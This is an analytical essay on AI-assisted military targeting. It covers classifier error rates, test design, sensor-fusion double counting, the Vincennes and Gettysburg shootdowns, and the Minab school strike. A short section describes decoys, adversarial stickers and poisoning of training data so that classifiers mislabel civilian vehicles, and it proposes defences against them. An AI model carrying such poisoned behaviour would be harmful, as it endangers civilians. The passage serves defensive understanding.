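The bottom row shows how an honest test can mislead. Launcher images are scarce, so testers may well build a test set that is half launchers, in which 95 per cent of the alerts are right. On a road where one vehicle in a hundred is a launcher, only 15 per cent of the same classifier's alerts are right, even if the terrain, weather and angle match the training data perfectly.

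The system flags an object only if its score reaches a set threshold. As with Patriot's criteria, a stricter threshold reduces false alerts but misses more targets. If a stricter threshold lowered the false-flag rate to 0.5 per cent but found only 70 per cent of the launchers, the system would flag 7 launchers and about 5 other vehicles, and miss 3 launchers. A threshold that suits choosing places to photograph again may be far too loose for choosing targets to strike.

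As with Patriot in 2003, a small error rate produces more errors as volume grows. In MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* (2025), Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, describes using AI to sift "millions" of detections a day (the article prints "detectors"). If 1 per cent of a million daily detections were false, there would be 10,000 false detections a day.

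Base rates also explain why some American planners accept more risk at sea. Manson has heard the argument that once a war has begun and commercial ships have had time to leave an area, nearly everything still there is hostile, so an algorithm that can detect only that something is present may be good enough. If 900 of every 1,000 vessels were hostile, more than 99 per cent of the example system's alerts would be correct. But the system would still flag 5 of the other 100 vessels, the same proportion as before, so the higher share of correct alerts would not make those vessels any safer. The argument also fails if the commercial ships have not left.

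### Published comparisons with people

Few public figures compare Maven with human analysts. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarises the best known, which Bloomberg reported in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. The summary gives no false-positive rate, so readers cannot use it to calculate what share of Maven's alerts were right. It also does not say whether the analysts and the software had the same images and the same amount of time.

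Speed can outweigh a lower hit rate. Suppose analysts find 84 per cent of the targets in the images they examine but have time for only a tenth of the images. They will find about 8 per cent of all the targets, while software that examines every image finds 60 per cent. This is a strong reason to let software search first, but not to accept its labels, since it examines ten times as many images and has ten times as many chances to raise a false alert.

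The same summary says that Maven's training data emphasised deserts and that its success rate fell elsewhere. This is hard to reconcile with American officials' estimate that its accuracy was below 30 per cent in the desert of western Iraq. The two statements may describe different versions of the models, or different deserts. Either way, a single accuracy figure for Maven is of little use without the place, season and type of object it applies to.

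Maven has probably improved since then. CSIS writes that "by all accounts" its performance has improved dramatically since the Scarlet Dragon assessment, but that assessment compared staff numbers, not the accuracy of the labels. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes Maven as distinguishing objects from non-objects "with high accuracy". Pierson goes further, calling the technology mature and institutions now the main obstacle, and wants machines to make the first pass over images by default. Much of this case rests on detecting change and following objects over wide areas, where a person looks again before anyone acts. Pierson also asks for checks across sensors, conditions and time when identification must be good enough to support a strike.

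Target recognition has worked less well aboard weapons. Manson says that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the drones the Pentagon has been developing for a war in the Pacific. Developers adapted Maven's algorithms using a large collection of data on Chinese vessels, and the algorithms sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer. But the software arrived late and was hard to adapt to many kinds of drone, and some drone makers preferred their own software.

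A more recent Air Force trial, DASH-2, tested tools that write plans rather than recognise targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* reports that AI tools produced 10 plans for striking a set of targets in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Not all of the AI's plans would have worked. The useful measure would be the time it takes to get one sound plan, including the time spent finding and discarding the bad ones.

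### Decoys and poisoned data

An enemy can also cause errors on purpose, either by changing what the sensors pick up or by tampering with the examples the classifier learns from.

A decoy that fools a person, such as a dummy launcher, may also fool a classifier, and camouflage can hide a real launcher from both. Small changes that a person would ignore can also make a classifier mislabel an object. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites experiments in which pieces of tape on a stop sign led image-recognition software to label it a speed-limit sign. The group concludes that people must stay in or on the loop because they can recognise attacks that algorithms cannot. A person can recognise tape on a road sign, but the argument is weaker for a good decoy or for a change of a few pixels that no analyst could see. An analyst who receives only a label and a coordinate cannot notice either.

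In data poisoning, someone slips altered or mislabelled examples into the training data, so that the finished classifier consistently takes, say, a type of civilian vehicle for a military one. Operators cannot easily spot this in use, because the program is working as it was trained to. An ordinary test may also miss it if engineers draw the training and test images from the same poisoned collection, because the test will then count the wrong labels as correct. The test images should therefore come from a separate source, with labels from people who did not work on the training set, and developers need a record of where every batch of data came from. Americans for Responsible Innovation says it is unclear how robust such checks are. Its paper contains no confirmed case of an enemy poisoning a military classifier.

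### What an adequate test contains

Before a force fields a classifier, testers should try it on images that match the places, seasons, sensors and viewing angles expected in use, and keep those images from the people who train it. The test set should include decoys and many civilian objects that resemble targets, with the civilian objects in realistic proportions. Testers should report missed targets, false positives and calibration separately for each condition, because an average across desert and jungle can hide the fact that a classifier fails in one of them.

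The test also has to be large enough. If a classifier finds 18 of 20 launchers, its measured hit rate is 90 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 68 to 99 per cent. Showing that an error is rare takes even more cases. To be 95 per cent confident that a classifier wrongly flags fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 examples without a single false alert. Those examples must be varied, because hundreds of frames from one video of the same bus do not count as hundreds of examples.

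The classifier is only one part of the system a military deploys. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for testers, calls for repeated testing during development, including tests of how people and machines work together and of "calibrated trust", meaning that users rely on a system about as much as it deserves. The Pentagon's independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), takes a similar approach in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The report recommends designed experiments, which vary conditions systematically to learn as much as possible from a few expensive trials, and careful surveys of operators' workload and frustration. It accepts simulation because no test range can reproduce every kind of battle, but says testers should keep comparing the simulation with physical results.

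Testing has to continue after fielding because the enemy, the landscape and the model all change. The report proposes building diagnostics into software to catch problems early. For a classifier, that would mean recording each alert and what the flagged object turned out to be. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the images in which the system flagged nothing, because a record of alerts doesn't include the targets it missed. Commanders need a limit agreed in advance, such as a false-positive rate above which they stop using the classifier in that area.

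Updates are harder to manage. Pierson objects that the Pentagon's process freezes a model once it is approved, which guarantees that it will become outdated, and proposes that officials approve retraining and performance monitoring along with the model. The overnight retraining for Ukraine shows the value of that flexibility. But a retrained model can do better on snow and worse on something the old one handled well. A force that retrains overnight needs a standard test it can run before morning, with images covering every kind of mistake it has already corrected.

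Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require vendors to complete a standard document, known as a model card, before the Pentagon awards them a contract. The card would describe their tests, the training data, suitable uses and known ways the system fails. Buyers could compare these cards, though their value would depend on whether anyone outside the company could check them.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's testing office

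Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which had malfunctioned in Vietnam. The office oversees tests of weapons under realistic conditions and reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. Lawmakers separated this oversight from the services that buy weapons because those services usually want the weapons to pass.

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work that hindered the rapid fielding of the best systems. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

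GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit published on 30 June, found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff took on more programmes than they could handle, some in fields they did not know, and lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. They told the auditors that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. They have an obvious interest in a larger office, but GAO's staffing figures support the finding of reduced capacity. Authorised civilian positions fell from 89 to 30 within a month and had recovered only to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes under oversight fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025.

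In a letter that Senator Warren's office (2026) published in August, Democratic lawmakers put the starting number of civilian positions at 126, which does not match GAO's tables. They also drew attention to a fast-track route for developing weapons. In February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on that route, and its staff feared that the services might use the route to avoid testing requirements. Congress had by then passed a law requiring the Pentagon to request enough money for DOT&E to do its job. The lawmakers argued that GAO's audit showed the Pentagon was not meeting this requirement.

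DOT&E's latest annual report, which covers fiscal year 2025, has no entry for Maven in its chapters on department-wide and Army programmes, so people outside the government cannot use those chapters to learn how often Maven's labels are wrong. Maven may still have been tested. The order to make the Maven Smart System a formal acquisition programme came only in March 2026, which may explain why it has no entry.

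By 31 July 2026 the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded an explanation, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). The watchdog group POGO has put copies of the reports and the office's oversight lists in its own archive.

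## Combining data from land, sea, air, space and cyber sources

A classifier's label is usually one report among several. A satellite image, a drone's video, a ship's radar and an intercepted message may all concern the same vehicle, and a commander wants one symbol for it on the map. Sensor fusion merges reports from several sensors or sources into one picture. It can correct errors, because one sensor may pick up what another missed, but it can also make a single error look like agreement among sources.

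### From separate reports to one track

Suppose a warship's radar detects an aircraft, and a patrol plane's radar detects one in nearly the same place. The software first converts both reports to the same clock and map coordinates. It then compares the distance between the two positions with the radars' expected errors to decide whether the reports describe one aircraft or two. If each radar is typically off by 100 metres, two reports on one aircraft will typically be about 140 metres apart (√(100² + 100²)). A system that accepts gaps of up to three times that distance would treat reports 300 metres apart as one aircraft. If each radar were typically off by only 30 metres, the typical gap would be about 42 metres, and a gap of 300 metres would almost certainly mean two aircraft.

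The system then opens a track, labels it with a number, and updates the position with each new report that matches. According to *Enhanced Multi-Target Tracking in Dynamic Environments* (2024), sensors that first detect a group of objects at the same moment may give different objects the same label, or give one object several labels, so that it appears on the map more than once. Software can merge tracks that lie very close together, but it may show two aircraft flying side by side as one.

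The system or an operator then labels the track as friendly, hostile or unknown, based on the aircraft's IFF reply, speed, route and radar emissions, along with any intelligence reports. More radar measurements will improve the position estimate but may not improve the label, so a force can track an aircraft very accurately and still misidentify it.

Finally, the ship sends the track to other units over a data link. The message has room for a number, a position and a label, but not for all the reasoning behind the label.

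Caveats can be lost when data from different sources are combined. In a hypothetical case, an analyst looking at a satellite image writes "possible launcher, partly hidden by trees". The shared map has a single field for the type of object, so the entry becomes "launcher". A cyber unit searches a hacked enemy network for anything about launchers in that area, finds an order for diesel, and reports it as supporting evidence. A drone crew, sent to look at the launcher, sees a long vehicle under a net and confirms it. By the time a ship gets the coordinates, the record lists sources from space, cyberspace and the air, although the analyst had reported only a possible launcher and the cyber unit and drone crew both knew what they were supposed to find.

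### Counting the same report twice

Suppose analysts start with a 10 per cent chance that a vehicle is a launcher, or odds of 1 to 9. They then receive two reports, each six times as likely to appear if the vehicle is a launcher as if it is not. Each report, on its own, multiplies the odds by six.

If the reports are independent: 1 × 6 × 6 to 9 = 36 to 9, and 36 ÷ 45 = 80 per cent

If the second merely repeats the first: 1 × 6 to 9 = 6 to 9, and 6 ÷ 15 = 40 per cent

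Treating a repeat as a new report therefore doubles the probability. In many real cases, a report is partly independent of earlier ones. If that were true of the drone crew's report, and it multiplied the odds by two, they would be 12 to 9, a probability of 57 per cent.

*Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) gives the general rule for two units that pool their beliefs, which is to multiply the beliefs together and then divide by whatever the units already had in common. In the example, each unit has odds of 6/9 after reading its report. If they share only the starting odds of 1/9, the combined odds are (6/9 × 6/9) ÷ 1/9 = 4, or 80 per cent. If they have both read the same report, they share 6/9, and the combined odds are 6/9, or 40 per cent. Knowing what the units have in common is harder than the arithmetic, because it requires tracking the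 origin of every piece of information that passes between them. Engineers call the failure to do this "data incest" or "rumor propagation".

Networks make it worse because reports can come back to the unit that sent them. *State Estimation* (2026) compares the result to the way a rumour becomes "true" in society. Suppose a ship locates a stationary object with a typical error of 100 metres and sends the position to an aircraft, which sends it back as if it were new. The standard formula for combining two independent measurements is:

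1 ÷ (new error)² = 1 ÷ (first error)² + 1 ÷ (second error)²

If both units apply it to every message, the calculated error shrinks although nobody has looked at the object again.

| Messages sent | Unit receiving | Error that unit calculates (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aircraft | 100 |
| 2 | Ship | 71 |
| 3 | Aircraft | 58 |
| 4 | Ship | 45 |
| 5 | Aircraft | 35 |
| 6 | Ship | 28 |

The true typical error is still 100 metres. With enough messages the calculated error approaches zero.

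A unit can't always correct for repeated data afterwards. *Online Reputation and Polling Systems* (2015), which studies the same problem in reviews and polls, describes a network in which one estimate reaches the last member by several routes. That member can subtract the extra copies exactly only if it also received the original estimate directly.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airlines and Iran's military. About seven minutes later, the ship shot down the airliner with missiles. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the crew's memories with tapes from the ship's Aegis system. The tapes show an airliner on a normal flight, inside its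 air corridor and climbing all the way.

The *Vincennes* first reported the airliner as track 4474, while the frigate *Sides* reported it as 4131. The Aegis computer correctly identified the two tracks as one aircraft, kept 4131 and dropped 4474. About three minutes later, the British warship *Manchester* joined the data link and used 4474 for a friendly aircraft at least 100 miles away. Anyone who remembered the airliner's old number could now call up the wrong aircraft, and the tapes show that an operator selected 4474 for five seconds shortly before the launch. But the investigators found that 4131 never stood for two aircraft at once, and they rejected the explanation that tracks had been mixed up on the link. They did not connect the reused number with the decision to fire.

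The identification signal misled the crew more. IFF equipment replies in several modes. Both airliners and military aircraft use Mode III, while the crew took Mode II as a sign of a military aircraft. The airliner sent only a Mode III code, but the sailor supervising identification saw the Mode II code 1100 on a separate display, and the ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14 fighters used that code. The display accepted replies from a window around a chosen point. Unlike Patriot's range gate, this window stayed in place until someone moved it. The supervisor selected the airliner while it was over the runway and left the window there for almost 90 seconds, so the aircraft flew out of it while the display kept accepting replies from Bandar Abbas. The investigators concluded that the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because atmospheric conditions that day carried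 signals unusually far. The main Aegis record, which ties each reply to a track, contained no Mode II code for the airliner.

The supervisor announced a "possible F-14". Within about a minute, another crew member had tagged the track "F-14" on the large screen and an officer had told the regional command that an Iranian F-14 was approaching, both omitting the word "possible". The command agreed that the ship could fire if warnings failed, but it had no usable live data link to check the claim, so its agreement added no evidence that the aircraft was an F-14.

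Others had doubts. A sailor on the *Sides* read the airliner's code and thought it was a pilgrim flight. A shipmate recalled that they both told the officer in charge, who did not remember hearing it. On the *Vincennes*, someone jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge it, but the label on the screen stayed the same.

The altitude reports were correct until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. In the last half-minute before the decision to fire, the sailor relaying track data began to report that it was descending. Three others on watch supported this, although the investigators could not tell whether they had done so independently. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed the reports on without checking the readout on his console, and later testified, "I had no reason to doubt them." The captain was watching a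 large screen that could not show altitude. The investigators thought the sailor might have misread the display or called out ranges that others heard as altitudes. Navy medical experts suggested that stress had led him to fit the data to an attack he already expected. One crew member remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which matched the aircraft's altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the missiles hit.

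The data in Aegis were largely right, and the investigators wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on those data alone. Senior officers disagreed about how much the misreading mattered. General George Crist, head of Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, doubted it, because an unknown aircraft was closing on the ship in the middle of a battle and not answering warnings. Crowe also thought the F-14 label was not critical, since the crew had already marked the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy". Regional orders required that marking for every track from Iran, which biased the assessment toward a threat before any evidence came in.

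The American military was investigating itself, so its opinion that nobody had been negligent is open to argument. The findings on altitude and IFF are much firmer, because they rest on recordings and the *Sides* supported them. The false account still spread. The *Vincennes*'s report that day repeated that the aircraft was at 7,800 feet and descending, and Crowe at first told the public that it had been diving outside its corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

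### USS *Gettysburg* and the friendly-fire losses of 2026

When the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 in December 2024, several of its crew's data sources were failing at once, but the crew believed the most important of these were working.

The War Zone lists the faults. The IFF system sometimes displayed old replies and sometimes failed to match replies with the network through which ships share radar data. Link 16, which lets aircraft and ships exchange their positions, had dropped out repeatedly. The ship had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the launch so that a helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead had radar trouble. According to *Five minutes of chaos*, Link 16 was down for about three hours that evening but came back more than two hours before the launch.

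The Washington Times (2025) reports that the sailors who did not know about the IFF fault had come on watch while the jets were returning to the carrier. Observers on the cruiser thought all friendly aircraft had already landed. The two jets appeared as "unknown" rather than "friendly".

A broken sensor can mislead people even when it produces nothing, because they treat its silence as evidence. Suppose 95 per cent of friendly jets answer a working identification friend or foe (IFF) query and missiles never do. Silence is then 20 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet, so it multiplies the odds that a contact is a missile by 20. If the IFF is down, silence is equally likely from both, and the odds should not change. A crew that starts with odds of 1 to 9 and wrongly trusts its IFF would arrive at odds of 20 to 9, or a 69 per cent chance of a missile, when the correct figure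 is still 10 per cent.

The investigators found that better information was available. A military lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly tracks where the picture had shown a missile, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The *Gettysburg* also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and had taken no part in planning that day's attack on Yemen. The air-defence plan for the night had not reached every unit. A list of which aircraft are due back, and when, can also help identify them, even when the electronics fail.

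The friendly-fire cases of 2026 so far provide little evidence about errors in combining data. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that Central Command's preliminary finding on the F-16 lost on 4 December is "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". This finding does not identify which sensor, label or person was wrong.

### Language models that summarise intelligence

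Much intelligence is written as prose, which staffs now use language models to summarize. Summarizing also fuses sources, and it can lose the same information that a data link can. Suppose an informant of unknown reliability says that a warehouse may hold missiles. An allied service repeats the claim, and an analyst's note cites the ally. An accurate summary would attribute the claim to one unconfirmed informant. A summary reading "multiple sources indicate that the warehouse holds missiles" drops the "may" and double-counts the informant by presenting one source as several.

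A small change of wording can greatly change the meaning of an intelligence judgement. The official American standard for intelligence analysis defines "likely" as 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" as 80 to 95 per cent.

The best measurements of dropped qualifiers come from summaries of scientific research. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models made findings sound broader than they were, even when told to be accurate, and three did so in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those written by people. A common form of the error is a change from past to present tense, so that "the treatment worked for the patients in this trial" becomes "the treatment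 works". In an intelligence report, the same change would turn "the unit used this building in March" into "the unit uses this building".

In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists checked about 3,000 answers to questions about the news from four popular AI assistants. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31 per cent of the answers, and major accuracy problems, including made-up details and outdated information, in 20 per cent.

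Neither set of figures is an error rate for Maven. The news assistants had to find their own sources, while an intelligence tool may work from a fixed set of documents, which should be easier. But intelligence reports contain more hedges and conflicting claims than most news. Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, but the problem may remain, because Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models tended to generalise more than older ones. The tools should be compared with a hurried human staff, who also make this mistake. The crew of the *Vincennes* lost the word "possible" in about a minute without any language model. A model can spread such mistakes more widely, because one recurring wording error can affect every summary that a headquarters reads.

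### Keeping sources and disagreements visible

The most direct remedy for double counting is to record where each report came from and keep that record attached as the report moves. For a sensor, the record includes the instrument, the time and the unit. For a human source, it includes an identifier that stays the same when another agency repeats the claim, so that software can count informants instead of documents. Agencies hide this information to protect their sources, but a coded identifier could show that two reports share an origin without revealing it.

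Units can also limit their reports to what their own sensors have added. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a network in which every member starts from the same estimate and shares only its new evidence, so the starting estimate is never counted again as new information. If the reports may not be independent, members can combine them conservatively, so that the stated error is never smaller than the true one. In the launcher example, a cautious rule like this would give 40 per cent whether or not the second report was a repeat. If the reports were in fact independent, that figure would be too low, and the force might let a real launcher go. That risk is usually acceptable when a strike can wait for another look, but it may not be for a ship with a minute to react.

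Displays should show the crew when sources disagree, not hide the disagreement behind a single answer. On the *Vincennes*, a useful label would have read something like "F-14? One military reply, not repeated. *Sides*: airliner." Showing every doubt about every track would overwhelm the crew, so the display should prioritise doubts that could change the decision. It should also mark every label that depends on a faulty sensor, so that an incoming watch on a ship like the *Gettysburg* would know that a missing IFF reply meant nothing.

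The 1988 investigators proposed several such changes, including an option to show altitude on the large screen and a way to make the IFF window follow the selected aircraft. Crowe suggested displaying the words "ascending" or "descending", and wanted a senior air-defence officer to confirm any important report that arrived just as the captain was about to fire. That check only helps if the officer reads the instrument, because asking the sailor to repeat the report would repeat the error.

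When a language model writes a summary, each sentence should link to the passage that supports it and keep that passage's words of probability unchanged. Staff can then check a random sample of the links every day and count how often the passage fails to support the sentence. Someone should read the original before a sentence goes into a target record.

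## Keeping target records up to date: the Minab school strike

A target record can be accurate when an analyst writes it and wrong by the time someone uses it. A barracks may become a clinic, or a warehouse may be turned into flats, while the coordinates stay the same. A missile can then hit the wrong people even if the sensors, the software and the operator all work properly. Something like this appears to have happened on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, when an American missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab.

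By mid-September the Pentagon had not published its inquiry. Satellite images and public records establish the site's history. Most of what outsiders know about the American side comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously, and some of it comes from a single person.

### A school beside a naval base

The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, an Iranian military force separate from the regular army. Satellite images from 2013 show the building and the base on one site. Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which summarises a CNN investigation. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) describes an image from 1 December 2025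 that shows people in front of the school and what looks like fresh paint on its walls and grounds.

This information was not secret. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* reports that more than 30 Iranian schools share the name Shajareh Tayyebeh and serve families with close ties to the Guard or other state institutions. Some pupils in Minab had parents on the base, and others were local children. Albergotti's (2026) article for the news site Semafor, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, says that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

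In March the New York Times reported the preliminary findings of the American military's inquiry, which Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) summarises. Central Command was attacking the naval base, and its officers created the coordinates from outdated data that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, had provided. They evidently mistook the school for one of the base's buildings.

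### The strike and the number of dead

The strike took place on Saturday 28 February, a school day in Iran. After bombs began to fall on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning, staff at the Minab school phoned parents and asked them to fetch their children. State media announced at 10:15 that schools across the country would close. Many children were still at the school when the missiles hit, some time between 10:30 and 11:30.

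That estimate comes from a fact-finding mission of three independent experts, which the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022 to investigate abuses in Iran. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) reports that the mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the base, and found that two munitions hit the school a short time apart. The first hit the lower floor. Children had moved to the floor above by the time the second hit it, and many of them died. The Associated Press could not verify how many munitions hit the school.

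The mission also concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact", which rules out a stray missile. This finding is consistent with an outdated target record, because a missile with a working guidance system flies to whatever coordinates planners give it. It does not show that the planners knew the building was a school.

Weapons specialists identified the munition as a Tomahawk, a long-range cruise missile. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) points out that only the United States fires Tomahawks in this war. Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, acknowledged in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. President Trump nevertheless told reporters in the summer, "I don't think it was us."

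The published death tolls differ, partly in what they count.

| Who gave the figure | Dead | Breakdown | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airwars | 157 named | 123 children, all 13 or younger, and 34 adults | Associated Press |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | Includes 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers | Shalev |
| Iranian state media | 168 | None given | Associated Press |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 children and 14 teachers | The New Arab |
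| Iranian authorities | At least 175 | None given | Human Rights Watch |

Airwars has the most reliable figure because its researchers spent months matching names to identities. It counts 157 to 168 people killed and 95 to 111 injured. The figure of 182 is probably a mistake. Arab News' *UN demands ‘justice’ after Iran school strike* reports that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, gave 168 as the total number of pupils, teachers, staff and relatives killed. Iran's government had cut off the internet and used the deaths for propaganda, so there was reason to doubt its numbers, but they are close to the independent count.

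### Which checks could have stopped the strike

A US official told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that an American analyst had identified the building as a school as early as around 2019. Intelligence agencies and military staffs did not share the finding widely enough, and the people who developed the target did not know about it. If it had reached them, it would very probably have prevented the strike. Military experts told Albergotti that a site is removed from the target list once someone identifies it as a school.

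One of CNN's sources similarly said that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the site, but that the results never reached the target database. The two accounts may concern the same discovery. Either way, the United States had correct information about the site that target developers did not see.

Target developers had warnings that their information was old. Three anonymous sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts calling for fresh verification, and that senior officers set these aside for "expediency". Xinhua's *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the same CNN report, names two databases that carried the warnings, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB) and the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS). The sources said that Pentagon leaders pressed subordinates for targets in the last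 stage before the war and for weeks after it began. Short of time, analysts first updated the records of missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile equipment that threatened American forces most directly. They left many lower-priority records unchanged, including some that were ten years old.

That order of work protected American troops, but it left the records that posed the greatest risk to civilians until last. A force has to find a mobile launcher again before striking it, because the launcher may have moved, but it can strike a building whose coordinates are already on file without looking again. A strike on a low-priority building could also have waited a few days, since the building could not move and posed no immediate threat. If commanders had heeded the warning, they would have had to either check the school's record or postpone the strike. A check would have saved the school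 if analysts had looked at a recent image and asked what the building was used for, but not if they had only confirmed that the coordinates matched the old record.

If rechecking the records for each of the about 1,000 targets struck on the first day took an hour, 100 analysts could finish in one ten-hour day. This is a rough lower bound, because the full target list was surely longer and some sites would take much more than an hour. But the United States and Israel chose the date of the attack, so analysts could have started weeks earlier with the oldest records.

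Another safeguard is the no-strike list. Wes Bryant told the Associated Press that people at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, where he became head of civilian harm assessments in 2024, knew the list was out of date. Congress had directed the Pentagon to create the centre in late 2022. Bryant said its work on updating the list stopped after Defense Secretary Hegseth shrank the centre. He is one of the few people to describe these problems under his own name.

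It is not publicly known whether the Minab school was on the no-strike list. Since target developers did not know about the school, it was probably missing or listed at the wrong location. A correct entry would have stopped the strike if staff had compared the target with the list. But a no-strike list adds little protection when it draws on the same intelligence databases as the target list, because a school missing from one will tend to be missing from the other. The people who maintain the no-strike list need outside sources, such as education ministries, aid agencies and public directories. In this case, a business listing might have been enough.

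An anonymous former Pentagon official went further than Bryant and called the bombing a natural result of the staff cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. That is hard to accept as a full explanation because the error was years old before the centre existed. The fence was up by 2016, and the analyst apparently spotted the school around 2019. The list was already outdated while Bryant worked at the centre. Still, the cuts removed people whose job was to find such errors. Human Rights Watch notes that American forces had in recent years used teams to advise on the civilians around a target. No published evidence shows whether a larger staff would have checked the Minab record before the war or spent its time on thousands of others.

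Reviewers would normally have had one more chance to catch the mistake in the 24 to 48 hours before a planned strike, when, according to Albergotti's sources, people confirm that the targets are legitimate and military lawyers scrutinise the target list. These reviews probably could not have caught it without new information. A lawyer who reads that a building belongs to a naval base will reasonably treat it that way, and a reviewer who sees a walled building beside the base in a new photograph may find nothing odd about it. Adding more reviewers does not help much when they all read the same record. Two Patriot batteries gave each other false confirmation in 2003 for the same reason, because they ran the same software.

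Striking at night could have saved lives even if every label had stayed wrong, because the missile would have destroyed an empty school. Planners can take this precaution with any fixed target near homes, without knowing which of their records are wrong. It has military drawbacks, because soldiers and officers also leave their workplaces at night, and a force that opens a war by surprise may not want to spread its first strikes over a whole day.

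### The dispute over AI's part

Within days of the strike, critics of military AI suspected that software had chosen the school. Albergotti reported on 18 March that human error was to blame, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, most of them unnamed. In this account, the people who build target lists failed to notice changes in satellite images or to enter public information about the school in the database. The Pentagon uses AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the base in Minab was a "deliberate target", which planners select in advance. It had probably been on a list the military compiled over decades.

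This part of the argument is well supported, because every detailed account since then points to an old target record, and nobody has published evidence that Maven or a language model selected the school. Among the sources of error described earlier, the strike belongs under bad data.

Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make such a mistake. Computer vision can compare two satellite images pixel by pixel and might have flagged the new wall and entrance. A reviewer who noticed something odd could have requested this comparison, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

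The result would have depended on which images the software compared. Between 2013 and 2016 the school gained a fence and its own entrance, so a comparison across those years should have raised an alert. Between September 2024 and December 2025 the main change to the school was new paint. In the same period, according to Amnesty International, the base gained new walls, gates and two probable guard positions. Software comparing only recent images would have flagged those changes too, and they would have made the site look more military.

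Detecting the change may not have been the main problem. If CNN's source is right, a surveillance tool had already detected it but the result was lost, and a better detector's result could have been lost too. In March, Albergotti thought that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target, but CNN's sources said in July that the databases had given them a reason.

Other people see the strike as a warning about automation. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports that a Ukrainian drone developer thought it exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress asked Hegseth in a letter how far the military had used AI in its strikes on Iran. The argument behind such concerns is that fast software can make an old mistake more deadly without adding any new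 ones. Suppose 2 per cent of a force's records of fixed targets are outdated. A staff that strikes 100 such targets a day will hit two wrong buildings, while one that strikes 1,000 will hit 20. The share of outdated records may also rise as the force reaches those that analysts considered less important and updated less often.

CNN's sources described pressure for targets, which supports this argument's point about speed. But the pressure came from Pentagon leaders, who might have applied it with slower tools as well. The idea that people trusted the software too much has less support, because no public evidence shows what the officers saw on their screens. If they dismissed an alert telling them to verify the record, they overruled the software on the one point where it was right.

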